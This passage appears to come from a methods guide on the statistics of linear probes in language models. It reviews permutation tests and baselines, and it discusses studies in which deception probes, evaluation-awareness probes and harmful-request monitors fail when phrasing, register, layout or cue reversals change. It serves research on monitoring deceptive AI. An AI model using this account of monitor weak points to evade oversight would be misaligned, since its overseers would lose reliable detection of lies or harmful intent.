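Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public competition leaderboards like Kaggle's. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$ and handles each submission as follows:

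1. Compute its average loss, such as its error rate, on the hidden test set.
2. If the loss is lower than the best published loss by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publish it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Contestants therefore learn nothing from small changes in the score, which are mostly noise. A second version, which needs no fixed step, requires a new submission to beat the best one so far by more than $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences between their losses on the $n$ test examples. For example, if two probes disagree on 20 of 100 examples, $s$ is about 0.45, so the new probe has to improve accuracy by about 0.045, or roughly five examples.

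The Ladder assumes independent test examples and a loss that is an average of bounded values. It allows any number of submissions, but its guarantee covers only the best score so far. Its error shrinks slowly, roughly as $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples. With 32 submissions and 1,000 test examples, the smallest error that the exact bound for the fixed-step version can guarantee with 95% confidence is about 0.31, which is too large to be useful.

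The Ladder did much better in practice than this bound suggests. Blum and Hardt attacked leaderboards based on 4,000 labels by submitting random guesses and combining the ones that scored well. The ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the second version of the Ladder stayed within the error expected from chance. On 1,785 real submissions to a competition with 3,600 public test items, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Neither test shows how it would do with a few hundred prompts from 20 templates.

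The Ladder also assumes that each contestant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples needed to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $M/\varepsilon^3$ for a contestant with $M$ accounts. Research groups that share a benchmark and read one another's results are similar to one contestant with several accounts. For an error of 0.05, $1/\varepsilon^3$ is 8,000 before multiplying by the number of groups, so writing a new test set would be easier for most probing studies.

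## What a held-out score has to beat

An AUROC of 0.5 is the right reference for a score only if the test labels weren't used to choose the layer. Otherwise the reference is higher, by an amount that depends partly on how correlated the layers' errors are. Researchers rarely know that correlation, but they can estimate the reference without it by shuffling the labels and repeating the analysis, because the shuffled runs use the same activations and so keep the layers' real correlation.

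### The selection-aware permutation test

1. Run the whole analysis on the real labels, including the choice of layer, and record the score $A_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that any relation to the activations is due to chance.
3. Run the whole analysis again, fitting a probe at every layer and choosing the best layer afresh, and record the score $A_b$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ shuffled scores.
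5. Compute

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: A_b\ge A_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

The shuffled scores form the null distribution. Their mean is the average score from chance alone, and a real score has to exceed their 95th percentile to be significant at the 5% level. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of $p$ counts the real run as one of the possible arrangements of the labels, so $p$ is never zero. The smallest possible $p$ is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.005 with 200.

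Shuffling the labels only at the layer that scored best on the real data doesn't account for how that layer was chosen. The null distribution then centres on about 0.5 and is too easy to beat.

The shuffle also has to keep the structure of the real labels. With contrast pairs, shuffling all the labels freely would give some pairs two positives, so the two classes would differ in topic, which they never do in the real data. Instead, the researcher swaps the two labels within each pair with probability one half. Pairs that share a template should be swapped together, because their results are correlated. With five templates, there are only 32 possible outcomes, so more repetitions cannot produce a very small $p$.

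Vicidomini used the within-pair swap on 45 pairs of common facts. The best of 29 layers scored 0.938. Over 200 swapped runs, the best layer's score averaged 0.588, with a 95th percentile of 0.664. No swapped run reached 0.938, so $p$ was 1/201, or about 0.005.

Two harder datasets of 250 pairs scored 0.792 and 0.638, and both also gave $p=0.005$. A $p$-value at its minimum is therefore a poor measure of signal strength. The score of 0.638 is below the floor for the 45 pairs, but larger datasets have lower floors, so each dataset needs its own null distribution.

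### The Bielik study

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested whether a model's activations, before it answers a question about a person or place, show that it has heard of them. Brzezinka used four Polish models from the Bielik family and names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each of these four categories had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka put each name into a short question and recorded the activations at the last token.

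The study fitted a logistic-regression probe at every layer. It also computed two training-free measures of how concentrated a layer's activity is in a few neurons. For these, it reported the score from the measure and layer that best separated famous names from invented ones. The table gives the results for athletes.

| Model | Concentration: best score | Held-out choice | Floor | Probe: best score | Held-out choice | Floor |
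|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.928 | 0.701 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.726 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.713 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.742 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 0.940 | 0.705 | 0.990 | 0.977 | 0.721 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.709 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.730 |

The chance baselines come from 10,000 shuffles for the concentration measures and 1,000 for the probes. The mean shuffled scores were around 0.65, and no shuffled run matched a real score. The held-out figures come from splitting the names in half 200 times.

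Choosing the layer on separate names lowered the scores by only 0.002 to 0.018, even though scores from chance alone averaged 0.15 above 0.5. These figures are compatible because the 0.15 applies to layers with no signal, while scores near 1 have little sampling error and little room to rise by luck. Subtracting 0.15 from a real score would therefore overcorrect it.

#### Folded scores

Brzezinka folded every AUROC about 0.5, reporting the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a score of 0.35 would become 0.65. This suits the concentration measures, because nobody knew in advance whether famous names would give higher or lower values. But folding is another choice made with the test labels, and it raises the score expected by chance above 0.5.

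With 42 names per class, the AUROC of a useless layer has a standard error of 0.063. If the researcher fixes that layer in advance, folding (replacing any AUROC below 0.50 with one minus its value) raises its average score from 0.50 to 0.55 and its 95th percentile from 0.60 to 0.62. Choosing among layers and measures accounts for the rest of the increase in the score to beat, which reaches 0.70. The test stays valid as long as the researcher also folds the shuffled scores. Folding makes less sense for a trained probe because the probe already predicts which class should score higher, so a held-out AUROC of 0.35 is a failure.

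#### One shuffle is not enough

In the main comparison, the best scores from a single shuffle were 0.62 to 0.64, well below the floors. Brzezinka also tried to predict which of the 42 famous athletes a model would describe correctly, and compared each probe with only one shuffle. The shuffled scores ranged from 0.666 to 0.870 across models and grading thresholds, partly because the class sizes differed. The 11B model's probe scored 0.929 against a shuffled score of 0.744, and Brzezinka calls this result suggestive rather than established.

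Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) had a similar problem in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They trained probes on four models to distinguish right from wrong answers to medical exam questions, and tested them on answers written in four styles. As a check, they also trained probes on shuffled labels, and these probes' scores averaged 0.488 over all layers. But their scores for the real labels came from whichever layer did best on the test data. When the layer was chosen the same way for the shuffled-label probes, their scores averaged 0.557 and reached 0.622.

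Most of the real scores were close to 0.7 or higher, but the lowest, for the smallest model on clinical notes, was 0.607. Mishra and colleagues give one shuffled score for each model and style, which isn't enough to tell whether 0.607 is better than chance.

#### Choices that the shuffled runs leave out

The test corrects only for choices that every shuffled run repeats. Brzezinka capped activations at the 99th percentile before computing the concentration measures, to limit the effect of extreme values. Of four settings tried on the smallest model, this one gave the highest scores, with one measure reaching 0.944 compared with 0.890 to 0.910 under the others. If Brzezinka had picked the cap for its score, the floor would be slightly too low, because the shuffled runs did not search over caps. The real scores are so far above the floor that this would not change the conclusion.

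### What each further comparison rules out

A permutation test can show that activations are related to labels, but not why. Other comparisons rule out particular explanations.

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Control task | the probe memorised words or topics |
| Untrained network | the text and the architecture are enough, without any training |
| Classifier on the text or its length | a surface feature of the prompts predicts the label |
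| Probe on first-layer embeddings | individual words predict the label |
| Random directions | almost any direction separates the two classes |

#### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 for probes that predict parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. No network can have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

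Selectivity can change how we interpret the layer with the most accurate probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, were 0.6 percentage points more accurate than probes on the second, but their selectivity was 5.4 points lower. The first layer may therefore have scored higher because it makes words easier to identify, not because it represents grammar better.

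In the invented dataset about beginners, the equivalent control task would give each activity a random label, such as 1 for chess and 0 for pottery. A probe could score well by memorising these labels if the same activities appeared in training and test. A split by topic would put each activity in only one of the two sets, so the probe would score at chance on the control task.

#### Untrained networks

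*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of voxels tested found voxels whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The paper argues that methods for interpreting neural networks can go wrong in similar ways, and proposes comparing a trained network to copies with random weights.

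One of its experiments used probes to predict whether film reviews were positive, with the trained language model BERT and 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only probes on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better. Probes on random networks can perform this well on reviews because a random vector for each word still identifies the word, so the average over a review's tokens depends on which words it contains.

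A trained network that fails this comparison may still contain the information. The result only means that training was not needed to make the information readable, as with some of the untrained twins in the EEG evaluation.

#### Words, length and first-layer embeddings

Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, probed Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, for positive and negative sentiment. The probe scored 100% on the input embeddings, before the first layer had computed anything, even though none of the test adjectives were in its training set. Positive adjectives have similar embeddings, so new ones lie near those in the training set.

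A shuffled-label control did not reveal the problem. At layer 3, the real probe's accuracy exceeded the control's by 0.73, because the embeddings do predict the label. That gap implies a control accuracy of about 0.27, far lower than chance would likely produce if the 48 prompts were independent, so one shuffle estimates chance poorly when the prompts are so closely related.

Leung then changed the task so that no single word determined the label. "Not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. Accuracy on the embeddings was exactly 50% and rose to 100% by layer 8. This is much better evidence that the model combines the words, although it does not show which components do so.

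The embedding baseline works here because Leung averaged the activations over all tokens. If a probe instead reads activations at a final question mark shared by all prompts, the baseline cannot show whether the probe merely detects "never" or "often" copied from earlier in the prompt. Checking this requires a classifier that uses the whole text, such as one based on word counts.

Answer length alone can be a strong predictor of correctness. In the rewritten answers used by Mishra and colleagues, the correct ones tended to be longer, and a classifier that saw only the word count scored 0.60 to 0.77. They therefore repeated the experiment with the original exam answers, where length was almost uninformative at 0.52. The probes averaged 0.653 on the original answers, compared with 0.775 on the rewritten textbook-style answers. They conclude that length does not explain the signal. The probes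 clearly detect more than length, but length may account for part of the higher score on the textbook-style answers.

#### Random directions

Yen changed one year in each of 176 biographies and had a model split them into separate claims. The model sometimes replaced the altered year with the true one from memory. Yen tested whether a probe trained on a different task, in which a passage agreed or conflicted with a known answer, could detect these corrections.

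The probe distinguished conflicting claims from ordinary ones with a best AUROC of 0.94. It reached 0.98 in a tighter comparison between 108 claims that restored the true year and 62 that copied the altered one. Both results passed a permutation test that took the best of 21 layers, with $p=0.0005$. But at the layer that scored 0.98, 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91.

These results are compatible because the two null distributions differ. Shuffling the labels of independent claims in groups of 108 and 62 gives an AUROC between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of cases at a single layer. The real groups are much easier to separate: a probe fitted directly to the claims scored 0.98 to 1.00 at every layer. When two groups differ this much, many arbitrary directions separate them well, some with the sign reversed. The permutation test therefore rules out chance, but it does not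 show that the direction learned from the other task separates the claims better than an arbitrary direction would.

Yen then compared every layer with 2,000 random directions and corrected for testing 21 layers. Only the last layer was significant. When Yen drew the random directions to match the spread of the claims' activations, no layer was significant. Yen had decided in advance to require success in at least half the layers, and concluded that most layers did not carry a transferable signal.

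The number of shuffles matters when each layer is tested separately. With 100 shuffled-label probes, the smallest possible $p$ is about 0.01. Correcting for 21 layers raises it to about 0.21, so no single layer could have reached significance. Comparing the best real layer with the best shuffled one avoids this correction.

Random directions are most useful as a baseline when a researcher applies a probe from one dataset to another without refitting it. They are usually easy to beat when the probe's training and test data come from the same source.

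*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the activations as a baseline. Refitting a linear probe after the rotation doesn't provide a useful comparison, because the probe's weights can rotate too. With an ordinary squared penalty and no rescaling of individual dimensions, its score does not change. Applying the original probe to the rotated activations amounts to testing a random direction.

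### Giving baselines the same freedom

A baseline needs as many chances to score well by luck as the probe gets. For an untrained network, the researcher should take the best layer of each random copy. For a text classifier, the researcher should tune its settings on the same data used to choose the probe's layer. A baseline such as input length may have nothing to tune. If so, the researcher should choose the probe's layer on separate data to keep the comparison fair.

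Mishra and colleagues' strongest baseline was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. On Llama-3-8B, this baseline and the probe both averaged 0.77 across the four styles. But for each style, the probe used whichever of about 16 layers had the best test score, while the baseline involved no choice of layer.

When the layer was chosen using only the textbook style, the probe averaged about 0.65 on the other three styles, compared with about 0.75 for the baseline. The tie therefore depended on how the layer was chosen. The probe still has a practical advantage, since it gives a score before the model generates an answer.

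### Findings as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat every explanation of a network as an estimate from limited data. They should report its uncertainty, test it against stated alternatives and say what kind of claim it supports. The paper distinguishes four ways in which a finding can fail:

- The estimate is noisy, or the researcher has not corrected for multiple comparisons.
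- Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network badly.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The researcher measured something other than what the claim is about, for example by treating a readable property as evidence that the network computes it.

A selection-aware permutation test deals with part of the first problem. The paper describes the third problem as the deepest, and testing against random networks as a low bar. Probes have the third problem because many directions can separate the same training data, so a significant score does not single out one of them as the network's own.

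The paper argues that many of the proposed fixes for these failures, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are already statistical. This is its reply to the objection that better interpretability methods, rather than more statistics, will fix the failures. It also exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses.

There is a strong case for reporting uncertainty and null distributions, and most of these tests need little computation once a researcher has stored the activations. But researchers still have to decide which alternatives matter, and their choice can change the result. For example, whether Yen's last-layer result was significant depended on how the random directions were drawn.

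### Confounds that survive the tests

A probe can beat shuffled labels by detecting any real difference between the two classes, even one the researcher didn't mean to study. Invented names differ from famous ones in more than familiarity. For example, the number of tokens in an athlete's name separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.612 or 0.681, depending on how the model splits words.

Brzezinka used the obscure real names to separate these explanations. The concentration measures distinguished famous from obscure athletes (AUROC 0.971 to 1.000), so the main result does not depend on invented names. They also distinguished obscure athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.699 to 0.824, although the models should have had almost no information about either group. Some of the original signal may therefore come from how the names are built.

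A probe can also depend on wording that is the same for both classes. Brzezinka trained probes on one kind of entity and tested them on another. Probes scored 0.985 to 0.998 between athletes, writers and musicians. In the three larger models, scores were lower when cities were involved, falling to 0.637 for a probe trained on cities and tested on athletes. The prompts also asked "who is" about people but "what is" about cities.

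Brzezinka repeated the test for cities and writers with a question that suits both, "What do you know about …?" Probes trained on writers then scored 0.999 to 1.000 on cities in all four models, so the drop in that direction came from the question. Probes trained on cities still scored only 0.816 on writers in the largest model, a drop that the difference in questions cannot explain.

The original probes had scored at least 0.988 on their own kind of entity. A permutation test within one kind could not have revealed that the probes depended on the question, because famous and invented names of that kind always appeared in the same question.

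## How toy pairs differ from deployment prompts

Held-out pairs from a toy dataset have the same layout, length, style and difficulty as the training pairs, so a probe that relies on one of these features scores as well on them as a probe that detects the intended property. Brzezinka's probes, for instance, scored almost perfectly on the kind of entity they were trained on, even though they relied partly on how the question was worded. Deployment prompts vary in all these ways, which can lower a probe's score substantially.

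### Why held-out pairs cannot reveal a shortcut

Suppose a model stores the property along one direction of its activations and a cue, such as the prompt's layout, along another direction at right angles to it. Let $t$ be +1 for prompts with the property and −1 for prompts without it, and let $c$ be +1 or −1 for the cue. Let $m_t$ and $m_c$ measure how strongly the activation depends on each. If the cue matches the property in every toy pair, a difference-of-means probe gives, up to a constant factor,

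$$\text{score}=m_t^2\,t+m_c^2\,c.$$

Held-out pairs also have $c=t$, so the score has the right sign even if $m_t$ is zero and the probe has learned nothing about the property. A prompt with the property but without the cue scores $m_t^2-m_c^2$, which is negative if the cue is stronger. Because the strengths are squared, a cue twice as strong as the property contributes four times as much to the score.

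Suppose the training data are decorrelated, meaning that all four combinations of property and cue appear equally often. The cue then averages zero in each class and drops out of the difference of means, so the score depends only on the property. Real networks do not separate features this neatly, but decorrelated data can often remove a shortcut without any change to the network.

### Layout

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts. Earlier probes for it learned to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat, which also differ in layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, published in March 2026, separates layout from context with a two-by-two design:

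| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | questions from three standard benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) | ShareGPT messages that a language model rewrote as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark | first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with AI systems |

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the chat messages. The experiment therefore used 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 chat messages with nearly the same spread of lengths. It did not match the other two sets for length; the rewritten messages were slightly longer and the MuTual lines were shorter.

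The standard probe was a logistic regression on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained only on the benchmark questions and the original chat messages. A second probe was trained on all four sets, so that layout no longer predicted the label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation at layer 24.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | Chat messages | Rewritten chat messages |
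|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Decorrelated | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's labels clearly depended on layout. When the experimenter rewrote chat messages in multiple-choice format, the probe labelled between 94.3% and 94.6% of them as evaluation at all five layers tabulated, so the choice of layer does not explain the result. Formality does not explain it either, because the probe labelled almost none of the messages as evaluation when the experimenter rewrote them in an academic tone but kept them free-form. Some early multiple-choice rewrites accidentally included an answer, and the probe labelled only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation until the experimenter removed those answers.

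It is less clear that the standard probe misjudged evaluation awareness. A chat message recast as a four-option multiple-choice question looks like a test, and a model could reasonably represent it as one. The MuTual lines come from a benchmark, but the opening line of a dialogue gives little sign of a test, so labelling it as deployment is not clearly a mistake.

The improvement to 7.2% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the decorrelated probe was tested on a held-out 20% of the same four sets and could have learned to recognise the sets themselves. For example, it might distinguish genuine benchmark questions from a language model's rewrites by their wording. Both probes were also applied to 920 requests from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and labelled none of them as evaluation. Benchmark prompts count as evaluation prompts in this experiment, so the decorrelated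 probe missed every evaluation prompt from a new source.

### Cue words and phrasing

Probes that detect malicious requests can also depend on phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's activation to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They used seven models from three families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. When the training and test prompts came from the same two datasets, accuracy was at least 98.8% for every model.

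They then tested the same classifiers on three datasets they had not trained on. Accuracy was 79.2% to 95.2% on harmless instructions, but 0.0% to 30.5% on harmful requests from HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% on those from AdvBench. Using the first or middle layer instead of the last did not help much. On three of the models, accuracy on AdvBench was between 23% and 46% at every layer they tried.

Each new dataset contained only one class, so these figures are accuracies at a fixed threshold. An accuracy near zero is a serious failure for a monitor using this threshold, but it does not imply an AUROC near zero, because the classifier might still rank harmful requests above harmless ones.

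To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless, keeping the grammar and length. The classifiers correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these new requests as harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless requests from two of the datasets without changing their meaning, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the false alarms came largely from the phrasing. Some of the replacement text may have been odd, however, because the researchers had told GPT-4o to use harmless words that looked or sounded like the originals.

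The probes also raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. On the original datasets, a simple classifier using only word counts had scored between 84% and 100%, so the probes' high scores there were poor evidence that they detected harmful intent.

### Register

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether deception probes still work when a model writes in a different style. To produce the training data, each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once under an honest system prompt and once under a prompt asking for false answers. For each of four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on held-out examples.

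Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including slang and formal academic prose. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.759 for the 4-billion, 0.609 for the 12-billion and 0.485 for the 27-billion. Kumar attributes these results to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which changes their activations more.

The original probes may not have detected deception. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct, because the model had failed to lie. Kumar scored these answers separately in two of the models and found an AUROC of 0.998 or 0.999, about the same as for successful lies. The probe could be detecting an intention to deceive, or just the system prompt that asked for deception. Testing on held-out pairs cannot distinguish these explanations, because every example labelled deceptive has such a prompt.

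### Scripted replies and instructed lies

Many lie-detection datasets use scripted replies, which the researcher writes and inserts into the conversation for the model to process. In deployment, a monitor has to classify replies that the model generates itself.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026) tested nine existing probes on replies that three models generated themselves. Each model answered 1,486 factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in one of 15 roles whose beliefs contradict the facts. For example, a model playing a conspiracy theorist says that the Moon landing was staged. Each of the 8,916 replies counts as honest or false depending on whether it matches what the ordinary assistant believes.

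In this dataset, the system prompt alone reveals whether a reply is true. The study therefore added a second test that placed both replies after the role's system prompt, so that a probe could succeed only by using the reply itself.

Three further tests reverse cues that usually accompany the truth:

- **Likelihood:** the conversation contains a game that rewards wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.
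- **Persona belief:** the system prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, but it leaves the model free to agree or disagree.
- **Compliance:** the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction, while the wrong answer follows it.

The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with each probe described by its training data.

| Training data | Original system prompts | Role's prompt for both replies | Likelihood reversed | Persona belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
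|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions (logistic regression) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest or untruthful instructions (principal components) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
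| Answers to the follow-up "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| One pair, asking if the model is helpful | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| One pair, asking if the model is deceptive | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe: chat statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

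Six of the nine existing probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 with the original system prompts. When both replies followed the role's prompt, two of those six fell below 0.5. Eight of the nine scored below 0.5 when the wrong answer was the obedient one, which suggests that they had learned to treat obedience as a sign of truth. The ninth scored 0.956, but it ranked replies almost entirely backwards on two other tests.

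Scripting alone does not explain the failures, because seven of the nine probes did better when both replies were inserted after the ordinary assistant's prompt instead of the role's. The "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991. With the assistant's prompt, the true reply is also the likely and compliant one, so a probe can succeed by tracking likelihood or compliance.

Whether the low scores count as failures depends on the definition of lying. If a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, a model playing a flat-earther may not be lying when it says that the Earth is flat. The study judges replies by the ordinary assistant's beliefs instead, because users see the same false claim either way. A probe that tracks the role's beliefs would fail by the study's standard, though it might be correct under the first definition.

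#### The wording of the instructions

Probes trained on instructed lies also depend heavily on the instructions used. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe was trained on true statements that followed either an honest or a deceptive system prompt. The researchers varied the prompt pair, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer, then measured how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained.

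| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These percentages depend on the range of options tried. Natarajan and colleagues generated 57 instruction pairs for the study but compared only three layers on Gemma. Including very early layers might have raised the layer's percentage. The scores also came from a small validation set of 50 examples from each of three datasets. Even so, a study that sweeps every layer but uses only one instruction pair may leave its most important choice untested.

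On ten datasets of the model's own replies, the default instruction pair had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the pair with the best validation score had an average of 0.721. Choosing the best pair separately for each dataset gave an average of 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues chose those pairs using test scores, so that average is probably too high.

They also tested whether the best pair for a dataset stays the same on new examples. They divided each dataset in half and chose the best of 16 pairs on one half. That pair also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. The best instructions therefore depend on the kind of deception, but choosing them reliably would take more than half of the examples in some of these datasets.

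### Length and long conversations

Toy prompts are usually short, and many datasets contain only single-exchange prompts. A probe can fail when prompts are much longer, as Kramár and colleagues' averaged probe did when it missed almost every cyberattack request inside a very long prompt. Matching the lengths of the two classes, as the two-by-two experiment did, does not show that a probe will work on prompts much longer than any in its training data.

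There is less evidence about long conversations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* used single exchanges with a role fixed by the system prompt, and notes that models more often drift into such roles over many turns. It also cites work by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues that found large changes during a conversation in how models represent truth. If the direction for truth changes after 50 turns, a probe trained on single exchanges could fail even when the topic and style stay the same.

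### Saturation

Toy tasks can be so easy that every reasonable probe gets a nearly perfect score. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, built sentence pairs that differ in a word for gender, race, religion or age, such as "man" and "woman". They probed six models for all four attributes, and the AUROC was 1.000 in all 24 cases.

Let $s$ be the distance between the two classes, measured in standard deviations along the best direction for separating them. If both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, the best possible AUROC is

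$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is already 0.998 at $s=4$. In Hai and Li's 24 cases, $s$ ranged from about 8 to 40, a fivefold difference that the AUROC could not show.

Saturation can also hide the effect of new wording. When a language model paraphrased the sentences, the AUROC stayed at 0.984 or above in the three models tested. But the margin for error shrank, as $s$ fell in every case, for example from 8.3 to 2.8 for gender in Qwen2.5-7B.

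#### A low score that is not a failure

Hai and Li also made a mixed test set in which only 30% of sentences mentioned the attribute, and the other 70% were neutral and had random labels. AUROC fell to between 0.671 and 0.729. The random labels lower the highest possible score, so the drop is less severe than it looks.

Pick a random positive sentence and a random negative one. Both mention the attribute with probability $0.3^2=0.09$, exactly one does with probability $2\times0.3\times0.7=0.42$, and neither does with probability $0.7^2=0.49$. If the classes are far apart and neutral sentences score between them, a perfect probe ranks the pair correctly whenever at least one sentence mentions the attribute. Otherwise it has to guess, so the highest AUROC it can expect is

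$$0.09+0.42+\frac{0.49}{2}=0.755.$$

Most of the fall from 1.000 therefore came from the random labels. When some test examples contain no evidence about their labels, the score should be compared with a ceiling like this one, as well as with chance.

#### Choosing a layer on a saturated task

A saturated task gives almost no information about which layer to use. In Hai and Li's layer sweeps of two models, nearly every layer scored about 1 on the original pairs. On the mixed set, the best layer scored 0.9 to 6.0 points higher than the last layer, and it was layer 1 or 2 in five of the eight combinations of model and attribute. Kumar's interval for the best layer in the 27-billion-parameter model, which has 62 layers, ran from layer 9 to layer 61.

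This may be why ordinary validation gave layers 4 and 5 for two of the lie detectors in the September stress test. The rule was to take the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out examples from the probe's own training data. If many layers tie at or near 1, this rule favours an early layer, whether or not it works on other data.

For these two probes, the study instead reported layers 22 and 36, chosen on a separate role-play dataset. The table compares both choices on Llama 3.3 70B.

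| Probe and layer | Original system prompts | Role's prompt for both replies | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions, layer 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.520 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions, layer 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| One pair about deception, layer 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.505 |
| One pair about deception, layer 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |

With the original system prompts, the instruction-trained probe did much better at layer 22 than at layer 4, but it did no better when both replies had the same prompt. It also tracked obedience more strongly at layer 22. Choosing a better layer can therefore strengthen a probe's signal without making the probe measure the intended property.

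### What varied training pairs can restore

The new probe in the stress test was trained on the same kinds of true and false statements as an existing probe, plus questions for which the system prompt requires the wrong answer. For these questions, the true answer is unlikely and goes against that prompt. This small addition raised the AUROC on the compliance test from 0.105 to 1.000, and the AUROC with the role's prompt for both replies from 0.885 to 0.976. Leaving out chemical symbols, the one new topic, made almost no difference, so the gain came from the format of the added questions.

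The perfect scores on the reversed tests are unsurprising, since the training data were designed to remove those cues. The role-play results are better evidence, because the training data contained no such roles. On the two Gemma models, the new probe scored at least 0.900 on both role-play tests, though an existing probe beat it on one of them, by 0.934 to 0.900.

Removing known cues may leave others in place. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three reversed tests but only 0.171 when both replies followed the role's prompt, so some other cue must have caused the low score.

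Kumar also found that varied training data helped. Probes trained on ordinary answers and four of the styles averaged an AUROC of 0.979 on the other four styles in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 in the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar concludes that the collapse in the larger model came entirely from narrow training data.

The results do not support so strong a conclusion, because the layer also changed. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the first experiment used layer 27 and the second used layer 34. On the four styles kept out of training, the average AUROC was:

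- 0.485 at layer 27, with ordinary training data;
- 0.921 at layer 34, with ordinary training data;
- 0.983 at layer 34, with the extra styles.

Most of the recovery therefore came with the change of layer, and the extra styles added 0.062. Both layers had scored about 1.000 on ordinary answers, so a layer sweep on the toy data could not have shown that one was much more robust than the other.

### A failed probe does not mean a missing representation

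A probe can fail on new prompts even when the model has the information that the probe was meant to detect. Wang and colleagues' probes did badly on the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench because they had learned something other than harmfulness. When the researchers asked three of their models directly whether these requests were harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 99.8% of them.

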